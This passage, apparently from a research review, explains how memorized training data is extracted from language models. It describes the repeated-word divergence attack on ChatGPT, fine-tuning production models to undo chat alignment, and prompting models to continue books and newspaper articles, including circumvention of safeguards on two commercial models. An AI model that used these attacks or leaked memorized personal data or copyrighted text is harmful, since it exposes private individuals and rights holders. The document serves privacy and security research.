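For the passage with q = 0.162, a 90 percent chance of success takes 14 attempts. Researchers can calculate this without generating any samples, because q is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each true token in turn, and one pass over the text yields them all. The calculation requires the model's probabilities for text that the researcher supplies, so researchers have applied the method to models they could download.

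Greedy decoding with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model recovered 1.3 percent of 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile. With unlimited attempts, the figure was 9.04 percent. However, the greedy rate can overstate the risk from a user who makes only a few attempts. With fewer than about 17 attempts, less than 1.3 percent of the emails had at least a 50 percent chance of being reproduced. Limiting the number of queries therefore gives some protection.

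Given enough attempts, a model might produce text it never saw in training, so Hayes and colleagues compared training emails with emails the model had not seen. For 4.4 percent of the training emails, the model had a 90 percent chance of producing the email within 500,000 attempts. The same was true of only 0.3 percent of the unseen emails.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used the same probabilities to examine individual books. They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the chance that the model would produce the last 50 tokens when given the first 50. They counted a chance of 0.1 percent or more as extraction. This threshold is stricter than it may sound, because the model must give each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of about 87 percent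 on average.

Memorization varied widely between books. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights had memorized about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. When the researchers raised the threshold to a 50 percent chance, they could still extract 43 percent of the first Harry Potter book, but only 0.12 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta. In books published after the model's training ended, no passage had a chance above 10⁻¹³ percent, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations.

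### Copies with small changes

An exact match fails if the model changes a single comma. Researchers can instead count the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the output into the original, and accept any output within a limit, such as five. But even a limit of two replacements allows more than a trillion versions of a 50-token passage if the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Estimating their combined probability by repeated sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage.

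*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* describes a method that needs less computation. A program extends 20 partial continuations at a time, keeps the 20 most probable at each step, and adds up the probabilities of those that end up close enough to the original. The total is a lower limit because the program may miss some variants, but the method takes only about as much computation as generating 20 samples. The table gives the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that the researchers extracted from OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights.

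| | Exact copy | Within five token changes |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Chance of at least 0.1 percent | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The usual test thus found less than a quarter as much as the broadest one. Rates for Wikipedia text written after the model's training stayed close to zero throughout. Some of the changes were trivial. Llama 2 had no chance of reproducing one passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but a 78 percent chance if a version with different spacing around a dash also counted.

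None of this works when a product returns only text. For such products, *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduced near-verbatim recall, the proportion of a book that appears in the model's output in long, nearly exact blocks. Short scattered matches do not count.

### Telling memory from a good guess

A fixed length or probability threshold is only a proxy for whether the model could have produced the text without training on it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that every claim of extraction should come with a matched comparison that runs the same procedure on similar text the model cannot have seen.

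They show why with a method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. With Llama 2, the method worked for a much-quoted line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. Llama 2 may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but the method's success is not evidence that it did.

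The test ranks a suspected training passage against passages the model never saw. Suppose a researcher scores 999 unseen passages and accepts a 1 percent risk of a false claim. The suspected passage must then score higher than the tenth-highest of them. If it were also unseen, its score would be equally likely to land at any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it would pass at most 1 percent of the time. This limit holds only if the unseen passages are comparable to the suspected one, which researchers can try to ensure but cannot guarantee.

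The comparison confirms that short matches can overstate memorization. OLMo 2 correctly completed the last 10 tokens of 7.54 percent of the Wikipedia passages from its training data, and it completed passages outside that data about 24 percent as often. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore correct guesses.

Longer passages, by contrast, can have a tiny probability that is still far higher than it would be if the model had never seen them. For 50-token endings from books, the thresholds for Llama 3.1 lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A user would never get a passage with a probability that low by asking, so Cooper and colleagues propose reserving "extractable memorization" for text that passes the matched comparison and that the model is also nearly certain to produce within a realistic number of queries. Their definition also makes it unnecessary to ban long prompts, as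 the GPT-2 researchers had done, because a model asked to repeat a sentence will repeat an unseen one just as readily, so the repeated text fails the matched comparison.

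## The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT in 2023

When Nasr and colleagues ran their standard extraction test on ChatGPT in 2023, the model appeared to have memorized almost nothing. They tested gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI sold through its API, with random scraps of Wikipedia, as they had done with the open models. A chat model will not just continue a scrap of text, so they asked it to write the scrap down and then continue. In one example, it copied some image markup and then generated an offer of help instead of continuing.

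Only 0.02 percent of the 50 million tokens collected from ChatGPT belonged to a copied run of at least 50 tokens. That is about 10,000 tokens, or 200 passages at most. The next lowest rate was 0.031 percent, for the OPT model with 1.3 billion weights. The rate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which is not a chat model, was 0.852 percent, more than 40 times ChatGPT's.

Small models memorize less, but gpt-3.5-turbo performed so well that it probably wasn't small. The other possibility was that it had memorized plenty of text, but the chat template and trained refusals kept it from reproducing that text. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse requests related to extracting training data, and may have done the same with gpt-3.5-turbo.

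### What happened when the model repeated a word

Milad Nasr, one of the researchers, came across a way around both obstacles in July 2023. When he and his colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word such as "poem" forever, it wrote the word several hundred times, then switched to unrelated text. They call this divergence, meaning that a chat model stops answering like an assistant and writes text like a base model's. Most of this text was nonsense, but a small part matched web pages word for word.

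Other people noticed the strange output in early August but, like Nasr's team at first, did not realize that some of it was training data. A reader cannot tell from a paragraph of stray legal text alone that it is a copy. The researchers could tell only by searching for it in 9 terabytes of web text.

Some words worked far better than others. Asking for "company" produced training text more than 164 times as often as asking for "know". Words differed partly in how often they made the model diverge and partly in how much of the text after divergence was copied from training data. The word also affected the subject of the output. "Book" or "poem" sometimes led to paragraphs from novels and complete poems, and sexual words tended to lead to explicit text.

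### What 200 dollars of queries produced

The researchers extracted more than 10,000 different passages for about $200. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed successor to their paper, gives a count of 27,171 for the same budget. Several hundred passages were longer than 1,000 characters. The longest, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long.

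The attack made ChatGPT output training text about 150 times as often as ordinary prompts did. The multiple is large mainly because ChatGPT rarely output training text under ordinary prompts. The attack raised the share of copied tokens to about 3 percent. That is three or four times the rate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and about twice the rate for the larger RedPajama model, both under ordinary prompts.

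Much of the text was common web content, such as JavaScript, copyright notices and an alphabetical list of countries. The researchers also found the full abstract of a paper in *Nature* and bibliographic details of hundreds of other papers. The model exactly reproduced bitcoin addresses and the codes inside some web addresses, which almost certainly came from the training data because they are effectively random. Sometimes it combined two memorized texts, such as two common software licenses.

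To measure how often personal data appeared, the researchers labeled 15,000 outputs. They searched for patterns that match phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses, and had a language model flag details that such patterns miss, such as social media handles and names with birthdays. Then they looked up each candidate in the 9-terabyte collection. They concluded that 16.9 percent of the outputs, or roughly 2,500, contained memorized personal data. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data, 85.8 percent contained real details and the rest apparently contained invented ones.

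This figure describes what the model wrote under attack, not how often an ordinary user would see somebody's phone number. The lookup is also a weaker test than the 50-token standard. A ten-digit phone number is unlikely to match by chance, but a common name will appear somewhere in 9 terabytes whether or not the model memorized it. The researchers describe the people affected as "dozens of individuals", far fewer than 2,500, so many of the outputs must have repeated the same details or given business contact details. In the 2025 version, Nasr and colleagues counted only phone numbers and email addresses and found them in 1,455 of 15,309 divergent outputs, or 9.5 percent. They warn that their detection software is not perfectly reliable.

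The count of 10,000 passages probably leaves out a lot of copied text in the same output, because the hand search of 494 outputs found about twice as many copies, including near copies, as the automatic matching did.

Someone without a 9-terabyte collection would have to guess which outputs were copies. Nasr and colleagues tried the zlib ranking from the GPT-2 attack, which looks for text that the model predicts well but a compression program compresses poorly. At best, about 30 percent of the outputs it picked turned up in the manual search, and about 15 percent matched the collection exactly. The researchers call this high precision, which seems generous because the same ranking was correct up to 67 percent of the time on GPT-2. An attacker could still search the web for every output, as the researchers did, but that would only confirm copies of text already online.

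### How much more there might be

The model had written more than 93 percent of the memorized passages only once, and another 4 percent twice. By the Good-Turing rule, the next memorized passage had roughly a four in five chance of being new. The $200 of queries had evidently extracted only a small part of the text the model had memorized.

The total number of memorized strings is much harder to estimate. Using the full Good-Turing method, the researchers got a lower limit of 1.5 million different 50-token strings, but advised readers not to rely on it. With GPT-Neo, the method had needed about 500 million observations before its prediction stabilized, and they had fewer than a thousandth as many from ChatGPT.

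The researchers' own guess is far higher, at hundreds of millions of strings, or about a gigabyte of text. ChatGPT was producing new memorized strings faster than any of the downloadable models had, and the rate had hardly slowed when the money ran out. The guess assumes that the rate would then slow as GPT-Neo's did.

The strings overlap, which makes the two estimates easier to compare. A passage of 1,000 tokens contains 951 different 50-token strings, so in long passages each extra string adds about one token, or roughly five characters. On that basis, 1.5 million strings come to about 7.5 megabytes, less than a hundredth of a gigabyte.

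The lower figure can support a claim of "at least this much", since the method's estimate for GPT-Neo was too low. The claim that ChatGPT memorized a gigabyte of its training data is closer to speculation, and nobody outside OpenAI has measured the true amount. The estimate assumes that ChatGPT's output would follow the curve of a different model with different training, and early rates can mislead badly, as they did when the researchers compared Pythia with GPT-Neo.

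### Why repetition made the model diverge

ChatGPT stopped repeating the word, and some of what it wrote next was training text. These two effects need separate explanations, because models often diverge from the repetition without producing training text. In the 2025 version, all 12 open models that Nasr and colleagues tested diverged, but almost never into memorized text. The two Pythia models produced memorized text in less than 0.05 percent of cases, and the 65-billion-weight LLaMA in less than 0.14 percent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44 percent of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35 percent of the tokens in those outputs were copies. The copied text came from 23 documents and cost $113 in queries, or about $5 per document, compared with a cent or two per passage for ChatGPT.

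The main clue in 2023 to why ChatGPT diverged was that the attack worked only with single-token words. When asked to repeat a word of more than one token, ChatGPT either kept repeating it correctly or replied that the exercise would not be productive. The researchers studied this in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because OpenAI returned probabilities for that model but not for the chat model. After about 250 repeats of a single-token word, the probability of another repeat fell rapidly from 90 percent to less than 0.1 percent. With words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99 percent through several thousand repeats. The drop can't be explained by chance in sampling, since the model by then gives almost all of its probability to something other than another repeat.

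Breitenbach and Wood (2024), two engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox, reported in *Bye Bye Bye* that repeated strings of more than one token also made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverge and emit memorized text. OpenAI later blocked these strings too.

Nasr and colleagues suspected that a long repetition has the same effect as the special token that developers put between documents when they join them into one long training example. The model learns to ignore whatever came before this token, so a user who could insert one might make the model forget the conversation and start a new web page. OpenAI prevents users from inserting it. The researchers tested their idea on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, where they could inspect the internal vectors. As a word repeated, a vector that the last layer computes for each token quickly became similar to the one it computes for LLaMA's start-of-text token.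 Ordinary text did not have this effect. The test supports the idea that repetition resets the model, but it doesn't show that a reset causes a leak, because that LLaMA model did not emit training data when it diverged.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), mostly Google DeepMind researchers, later studied the divergence in models whose internals they could inspect. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* traces it to attention, the step in which a model updates each token's vector by mixing in information from the tokens before it. Attention weights, which add up to 1, determine how much each token contributes. Models give a disproportionate share of the weight to the first token of a text, a pattern known as an attention sink, which seems to help them write fluently.

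To do this, a model has to identify the first token. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, parts of the first layer mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself, which distinguishes it from the rest. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to this difference by making the token's vector very large, and later layers then attend to it heavily.

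A long run of one word disrupts this mechanism. Because every token in the run is the same, the first layer treats them much like a word standing alone at the start of a text. The neurons therefore respond to the repeated words as well, and later layers give those words the weight meant for the first token.

Yona and colleagues also prove that, as the run grows, the model's vector for the last repeat approaches the one it would compute for that word alone. This happens because the instruction before the run has a fixed length and shares the attention weight with more and more repeats. If the weight were spread evenly, a 10-token instruction would hold half of it after 10 repeats and only 2 percent after 490. This convergence may also explain why the repeated word influenced the subject of the text that followed. If the model treats the run as a new document that opens with "poem", a poem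 is a reasonable continuation.

They supported this by setting the output of the responsible neurons to zero, which shrank the unusually large vectors. They also wrote a small patch that holds one neuron at its ordinary value. With the patch, a LLaMA model that had previously stopped repeating the word kept repeating it. The patch changed the scores of three models on five standard tests by less than two points. The number of repeats needed to set off the effect ranged from about 450 in the first LLaMA to about 4,000 in a Llama 3 chat model.

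This explanation of divergence comes from open models with seven or eight billion weights, and nobody has shown that it holds for ChatGPT. Some words did not trigger the effect in Llama 2, and some details of the first layer were specific to that model. On the second part of the attack, Yona and colleagues write that how the leak happens "remains unclear". Their main example of a leak is a passage on 3D printing that the 12-billion-weight Pythia model produced after repeating a word. The passage paraphrases a page in the training data, so it would fail the 50-token standard.

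The best available explanation for the leak is still the 2023 suggestion by Nasr and colleagues that OpenAI may have trained on the same text many times. Like Meta with LLaMA, OpenAI had reason to train for longer than usual, and because the web has a limited amount of good text, longer training means repeating it. Nasr and colleagues ran their attack on models that other researchers had trained for different numbers of passes over parts of a public web dataset, and more passes led to more extraction. Repeated training would also explain why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had such a high extraction rate without a repeated-word prompt. But OpenAI has not disclosed how many passes it used, and the number of passes can't be the only factor. GPT-2 went through its training text about twelve times and copied much less, though it was also a much smaller model.

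### Whether alignment hid the text or removed it

Nasr and colleagues drew a general conclusion from the attack, that aligning a model can hide what it has memorized without erasing it. Their argument has four premises:

1. ChatGPT's weights contained the extracted passages, since the model wrote them out word for word.
2. Ordinary prompts almost never produce these passages. Given the openings of 1,000 of them, ChatGPT finished only 3.5 percent exactly.
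3. With the same openings, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct finished 75 percent exactly, and 84 percent to within about five words.
4. The important difference between the two models is that OpenAI trained one of them to chat.

If these are right, chat training changed when the model writes the passages and left the passages themselves in the weights.

The first premise is enough to show that the passages survived. The rest of the argument explains why ordinary tests miss them, and its weak point is the comparison between two models whose training OpenAI has kept secret. The researchers think OpenAI fine-tuned the two on different data, so they take the overlap as evidence that both models got the passages from pre-training, which usually lasts far longer than the training that follows. Models can forget memorized text if they train on other material for long enough, but this can take several passes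 through the data, and chat training is probably too short.

The researchers queried the chat model through its chat template, while the instruct model continued the text they gave it. Some of the gap between 3.5 and 75 percent may therefore come from the format rather than from alignment training. This matters to a developer deciding which safeguard to trust, but it doesn't affect the claim that the chat model still contained the training text.

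The choice of passages limits the argument more seriously, because all 1,000 were passages that ChatGPT had already written under attack. Any passage that chat training had completely erased could not have entered the sample. The test therefore shows that alignment failed to remove these passages, but not whether it removed others.

Open models allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can examine the same model before and after its chat training. In the 2025 version, Nasr and colleagues did this with the 70-billion-weight Llama 2. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) did it with the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, measuring how much of each of several books the model could reproduce. Both groups then fine-tuned the chat version to see how much memorized text it would reproduce again. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested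 other books, so the fine-tuning could not have supplied the text. The table shows these results beside those for ChatGPT.

| Model | What the researchers measured | No chat training | With chat training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Known passages finished exactly | 75% | 3.5% | over 75% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | Output tokens copied from the web | 4.11% | 0.0% | up to 1.44% |
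| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | Words of a book in matching runs of five or more | up to 92.0% | 10.5–24.5% | 49.7–80.3% |

The last GPT-3.5 figure comes from a different set of passages extracted by the same attack, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others in its row. It is still valuable because it comes from the chat model itself, so it doesn't depend on how that model is related to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

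In each row, the copying nearly disappears with chat training, and a large part of it returns after a little more training on other text. That would be hard to explain if chat training had deleted the passages. The Llama 2 result supports this argument least, since only about a third of the original rate came back. Nasr and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may hold more text that is difficult to extract. Chat training might equally have removed some of the text, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

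The Llama 3.1 figures may also overstate memorization. A five-word match can occur by chance or in stock phrases, the kind Cooper warned about, so part of the 10 to 25 percent that remained after chat training may not be memorization. Chance can't explain the longest matches, in which the base model reproduced as many as 2,680 consecutive words of a book.

### The objection that the text was already public

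A skeptic could accept these findings and still question whether they matter. The researchers recognized training text by finding it on the web, so anyone could already read it, and much of it was worthless boilerplate. The attack was also untargeted, so someone who wanted a particular person's phone number had no way to ask for it and would have done better with a search engine.

This account of the harm done by these 10,000 passages seems mostly right. The contact details of a few dozen people are an exception, because someone who put an email address on a web page years ago did not agree to have a chatbot give it to strangers. The page may also have been taken down since, as had happened with some of the text in GPT-2's output. But the repeated-word attack was a very inefficient way to find any of these contact details.

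The objection is much weaker as a reason to think that models leak only public text, because matching outputs against the web can confirm only leaks of public text. If ChatGPT had reproduced part of a licensed archive or a private document, the search would have found no match, and the researchers would have counted the text as invented. They searched by hand for 494 outputs and found no match for 344. Most of those were presumably nonsense, but only OpenAI could check them against the training data.

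The training process does not distinguish public pages from confidential ones, so a model can memorize either. But models mostly reproduce text that is repeated in the training data, and a private letter will usually occur only once, so private text may be harder to extract. ChatGPT wrote 93 percent of its memorized passages only once, but this does not show how often each passage occurred in training. A company that trained a model on medical records could reasonably expect a rate below 3 percent, but not zero. Nasr and colleagues advise against training and deploying language models for any privacy-sensitive use without "extreme safeguards".

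Even when extracted text is entirely public, it can reveal which public text a company used for training, and the company may want to keep that secret. The matches suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo's training data resembled Dolma or the Pile more than RefinedWeb, information about its sources that OpenAI had not published. Public text can also be protected by copyright. Some of the novels whose paragraphs ChatGPT reproduced may still be in copyright, and their publishers would care much more that a commercial product was reproducing the text than that it was already online.

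## Extraction from later production models through fine-tuning and requests for books

The repeated-word attack of 2023 worked well on only one model, gpt-3.5-turbo. Nasr and colleagues could not get it to work on GPT-4, although a later variant did work. The original attack extracted very little from Gemini. Either the other models had memorized much less, or the attack failed to extract much of what they had memorized. Researchers have since tried fine-tuning production models so that they stop behaving like chat assistants, and have also tried asking production models for particular articles or books.

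### Fine-tuning ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues reasoned that fine-tuning through OpenAI's service could teach a chat model to continue text again. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 texts, using the first few tokens of each text as the prompt and the whole text as the desired answer. One version used documents from the Pile, and the other used passages that ChatGPT had already leaked under the repeated-word attack.

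The researchers then prompted each model with 1,000 five-token excerpts from Wikipedia and searched the replies for runs of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in their 9-terabyte web collection. They excluded text from the fine-tuning examples.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Copied tokens | Replies containing a copied passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | nothing | 0.08% | 0.29% |
| GPT-3.5 | Pile documents | 4.27% | 10.23% |
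| GPT-3.5 | leaked passages | 16.87% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | nothing | 0.60% | 0.97% |
| GPT-4 | Pile documents | 4.80% | 11.49% |
| GPT-4 | leaked passages | 11.35% | 20.46% |

GPT-4 had resisted the researchers' repeated-word attack in 2023, but after fine-tuning, about a fifth of its replies contained memorized text. The model had evidently memorized plenty of text that the earlier attack failed to extract. Fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4.

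The rate for GPT-3.5 rose about 210-fold to 16.87 percent, but this multiple depends heavily on the tiny starting rate. In the researchers' larger test of the same model, the starting rate was 0.02 percent, which would make the increase more than 800-fold. The final rate is more informative. It is nearly six times the rate that the repeated-word attack achieved.

Fine-tuning on leaked passages worked much better than fine-tuning on Pile documents. The model may have learned to write the sort of text it had memorized best, such as licenses and terms of service. Nearly all the copied tokens came from passages that it produced only once, so it was not just repeating a few passages. The typical passage was about 500 characters long, and the longest was 2,610, close to the researchers' limit on each reply. Only five replies contained a phone number or an email address, a far smaller share than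 under the repeated-word attack.

A user can also target a particular document by giving a fine-tuned model its opening to continue. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the beginnings of excerpts from published books, about 315 tokens on average, and it produced the next 50 tokens exactly for 4 percent of them and the next 75 for 2.5 percent. This tests discoverable memorization. The rates are lower limits for text that OpenAI trained on, because nobody outside the company knows how many of the excerpts were in the training data. A fine-tuned GPT-4 reconstructed portions of several articles from the *New York Times*, which had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023.

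These results describe a fine-tuned model, which, as study co-author Cooper points out, was no longer the one OpenAI had deployed to its users. People using ordinary ChatGPT would still have gotten the aligned model, with its copying rate of well under 1 percent. The experiment does show what the public model's weights contained, because the fine-tuned version started from them.

People who use somebody else's fine-tuned model are the most exposed. Liu and colleagues warn that a customer who fine-tunes a model to write in a certain author's style could unknowingly publish that author's actual sentences. OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service, which will remove this risk for its own models but not for models whose weights anyone can download.

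### Asking for newspaper articles

Some memorized text can be extracted without fine-tuning. In *Extracting Memorized Training Data via Decomposition*, Su, Vellore and colleagues (2024) asked two unnamed commercial models for newspaper articles one sentence at a time. They recovered at least one exact sentence from 73 of 3,723 *New York Times* articles and 7 of 1,349 *Wall Street Journal* articles. They recovered more than 20 percent of the sentences in six of the *Times* articles.

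They counted sentences as short as eight words, far below the 50-token standard, so some matches could have occurred by chance. To check, they ran the same requests on 900 *Times* articles from 2024, which neither model could have trained on. In the first round, one model produced an exact sentence from 18 of the older articles and none of the new ones. The other did so for 8 older articles and 1 new one. These numbers are small, but they suggest that most of the exact matches came from memorization.

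A looser measure, which allowed a few wrong words in each sentence, gave very different results. By that measure, the first model reproduced something from 20 percent of the older articles, but also from 17 percent of the articles it could not have seen. Most of the apparent copying would therefore have appeared without any memorization.

### Whole books from four models

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract whole books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They chose eleven books that were in copyright in the United States and two that were not. Llama 3.1 was already known to have memorized most of these books heavily, so the selection made extraction more likely to succeed.

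The researchers gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more until the model refused, the model reached the end of the book or the query budget ran out. They supplied no other text from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request, but the researchers had to circumvent the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

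A model that recites a novel over hundreds of replies will drop lines, change words and add sentences of its own. Near-verbatim recall allows for such changes but leaves out short matches. A program calculates it in four steps:

1. Find the runs of words that appear in both the book and the output, in the same order.
2. Join neighboring runs if no more than 2 words separate them, then discard any block with fewer than 20 matching words.
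3. Join the remaining blocks if no more than 10 words separate them, then discard any block with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. Add up the matching words that are left and divide by the length of the book.

The gaps also have to be about the same length in both texts, which stops the program from joining unrelated passages. If m is the number of matching words left at the end and |B| is the number of words in the book, then

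near-verbatim recall = m / |B|

Suppose a model reproduces words 1 to 60 of a 1,000-word story, gets one word wrong, continues correctly to word 90, rewrites the next eight words and then reproduces words 99 to 130. It also uses a 12-word phrase from the story's ending. Step 2 joins the first two runs into a block of 89 matching words, keeps the run of 32 and discards the 12-word phrase. Step 3 joins the blocks of 89 and 32 into one of 121, which is long enough to keep, so the recall is 121 / 1,000, or 12.1 percent. If the model had rewritten 15 words instead of eight, the blocks would have stayed separate, both would have been too short to keep, and the recall would have been zero.

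The measure therefore tends to miss copying. It also leaves out passages that the model writes in the wrong order, and it counts a repeated passage only once. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block (words) | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
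| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

These were the most successful runs, but most experiments on books in copyright recovered 10 percent or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced by far the most text, reproducing more than 94 percent of four books (the Harry Potter book, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*) and at least 32 percent of three others. None of the four models reproduced anything beyond the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel, even though it was in the same pirated collection as the others.

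The table does not rank the models by how much they have memorized, because each figure comes from a single run with settings chosen for that model to extract as much text as possible. GPT-4.1's figure is low mostly because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text across the books when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter, but they had to supply more of each book themselves.

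A low percentage can still represent a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4 percent came to about 3,200 words, and the 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok 3 came to about 3,700. A long output may also contain no copied text. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones* because it retold the opening in different words, with the same characters and events. Copyright can cover more than word-for-word copying, so such a text might still matter in a copyright case, but it is not evidence of extraction.

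As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training. None of the models could continue its opening. The experiment stopped there, so the control covers only the first request. For the successful runs, the length of the copied blocks, which sometimes reached thousands of words, is better evidence of memorization.

The experiment shows that several production models had memorized some famous books and would reproduce them, in two cases without anyone bypassing their safeguards. It provides little evidence about ordinary books, because the researchers tested so few and mostly chose ones they expected to find. The results also apply only to the versions the companies were running in those weeks. By the end of November 2025, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat product.

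### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

Liu and colleagues made a much broader claim in 2026 after combining fine-tuning with requests for books. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model with public weights, to expand plot summaries into full passages, as a company selling writing software might. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 other books by 47 authors. They report that the fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of a book, including unbroken runs of more than 460 words.

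These two numbers measure different things. The second is the length of one continuous copy. The first is book memorization coverage, the share of a book's words that at least one output reproduces within a matching run of five or more words. To calculate it, the researchers divide the book into passages of 300 to 500 words, collect 100 outputs for each passage and compare every output with the whole book. For a book of 300 passages, that makes 30,000 outputs, about a hundred times as much text as the book contains.

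In a critique published in September 2026, Cooper accepts the long runs as genuine extraction but rejects the coverage figure. Cooper has a stake in how researchers measure extraction, having co-written the study of books from four models and helped design near-verbatim recall. But the objections concern the published procedure, so readers can check them themselves.

Cooper's main objection is that five words are too few. Any competent writer could produce a phrase like "two cups on the table", and the software even counts "don't" as two words. Pooling outputs makes this worse, because a phrase needs to appear in only one of them for its words to count as covered. If a phrase turned up by chance in 1 output out of 100 on average, there would be a 63 percent chance of finding it at least once in 100 outputs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the researchers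 reported coverage of 20 to 51 percent although no output contained more than 20 consecutive words from the passage it was meant to reproduce.

Cooper also argues that the summaries may reveal too much of the original text. GPT-4o wrote each summary at about half the length of the original passage and kept the events in order, so the summaries often contained the passage's names and distinctive words. Liu and colleagues removed any five-word run that appeared in both the summary and the output, but a model can reconstruct the original wording without copying such a run. In Cooper's invented example, the book contains "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. A model asked to expand this summary could easily write the book's eight words without having seen the book, and the procedure would count them as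 memorized.

Researchers could measure both effects with a negative control, by running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training ended. Cooper found no such test in the paper. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on machine-written stories, and they take the lower coverage that followed as evidence that the writing task alone does not produce their results. But GPT-4o still covered 19.4 percent of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* after that training, compared with 6.3 percent before any fine-tuning. Cooper objects that Liu and colleagues cannot treat the same figure as negligible in the control and as a fifth of a book in the main results.

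The 19.4 percent is not a reliable measure of false matches either, because *The Handmaid's Tale* is famous and was probably in the training data, so some of that coverage may be real memorization. After the same training on machine-written stories, Gemini and DeepSeek produced unbroken runs of 64 and 90 words from the novel, which are hard to explain without memorization. Separating false matches from memorization would require a book that the models cannot have seen.

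The long runs are much stronger evidence, because a model could not plausibly produce 460 consecutive words of a novel by reassembling a summary. Liu and colleagues also found that many long runs came from a different part of the book than the one summarized. This was true of 39.9 percent of runs longer than 20 words for GPT-4o, 21.1 percent for Gemini and 14.3 percent for DeepSeek. A summary is unlikely to reveal the wording of a passage it does not cover, so these runs are good evidence that the text was already in the weights.

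Their paper exists in at least two versions. The one Cooper quotes does not report how long the matching runs were. Another version does, and it adds two further controls, so it answers part of the critique, though the researchers may not have written it as a reply. The table combines that version's average coverage with its breakdown by length to estimate how much of a typical book the runs of each length covered. "Same author" means that the researchers fine-tuned the model on other books by the author whose work they tested.

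| Length of matching run | Share of book, different author | Share of book, same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 words | 37% | 32% |
| 10 to 19 words | 6% | 2% |
| 20 to 49 words | 3% | 0.6% |
| 50 words or more | 3% | 0.6% |
| Total coverage | 49% | 35% |

These numbers support Cooper for the average book, and Liu and colleagues for a few very popular ones. For the average book, most of the coverage consists of runs of fewer than ten words, and counting only runs of at least 50 words would reduce coverage from about half the book to about 3 percent. For the very popular ones, runs of at least 50 words covered much more of the text with GPT-4o, including 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44 percent of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. The headline figure of 85 to 90 percent is still too high for these books, but GPT-4o had clearly memorized large parts of them.

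The additional controls compare the tested books with unrelated books and with outputs written for those unrelated books. They limit how many matches can be attributed to common phrases, but they do not test for leaking, because the prompts for an unrelated book did not contain summaries of the tested one. Cooper's proposed experiment on recent books would address both problems and would be the most direct way to settle the argument.

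Liu and colleagues also report that the three models memorized largely the same words of the same books, and conclude that the companies trained on much the same data. This conclusion rests on the disputed coverage measure, and models given the same summary might well produce the same short phrases without shared training data. The researchers also searched for the longest runs in two collections of web text totaling about 8 trillion tokens, to see whether the models could have learned them from excerpts online. About 90 percent of runs longer than 150 words were missing, but only about 13 percent were missing when the researchers ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, so most of these passages were on the web. The models may have learned from complete copies, since 80 of the 81 books were in collections of pirated books, but the web search is weaker evidence for this than the 90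 percent figure suggests.

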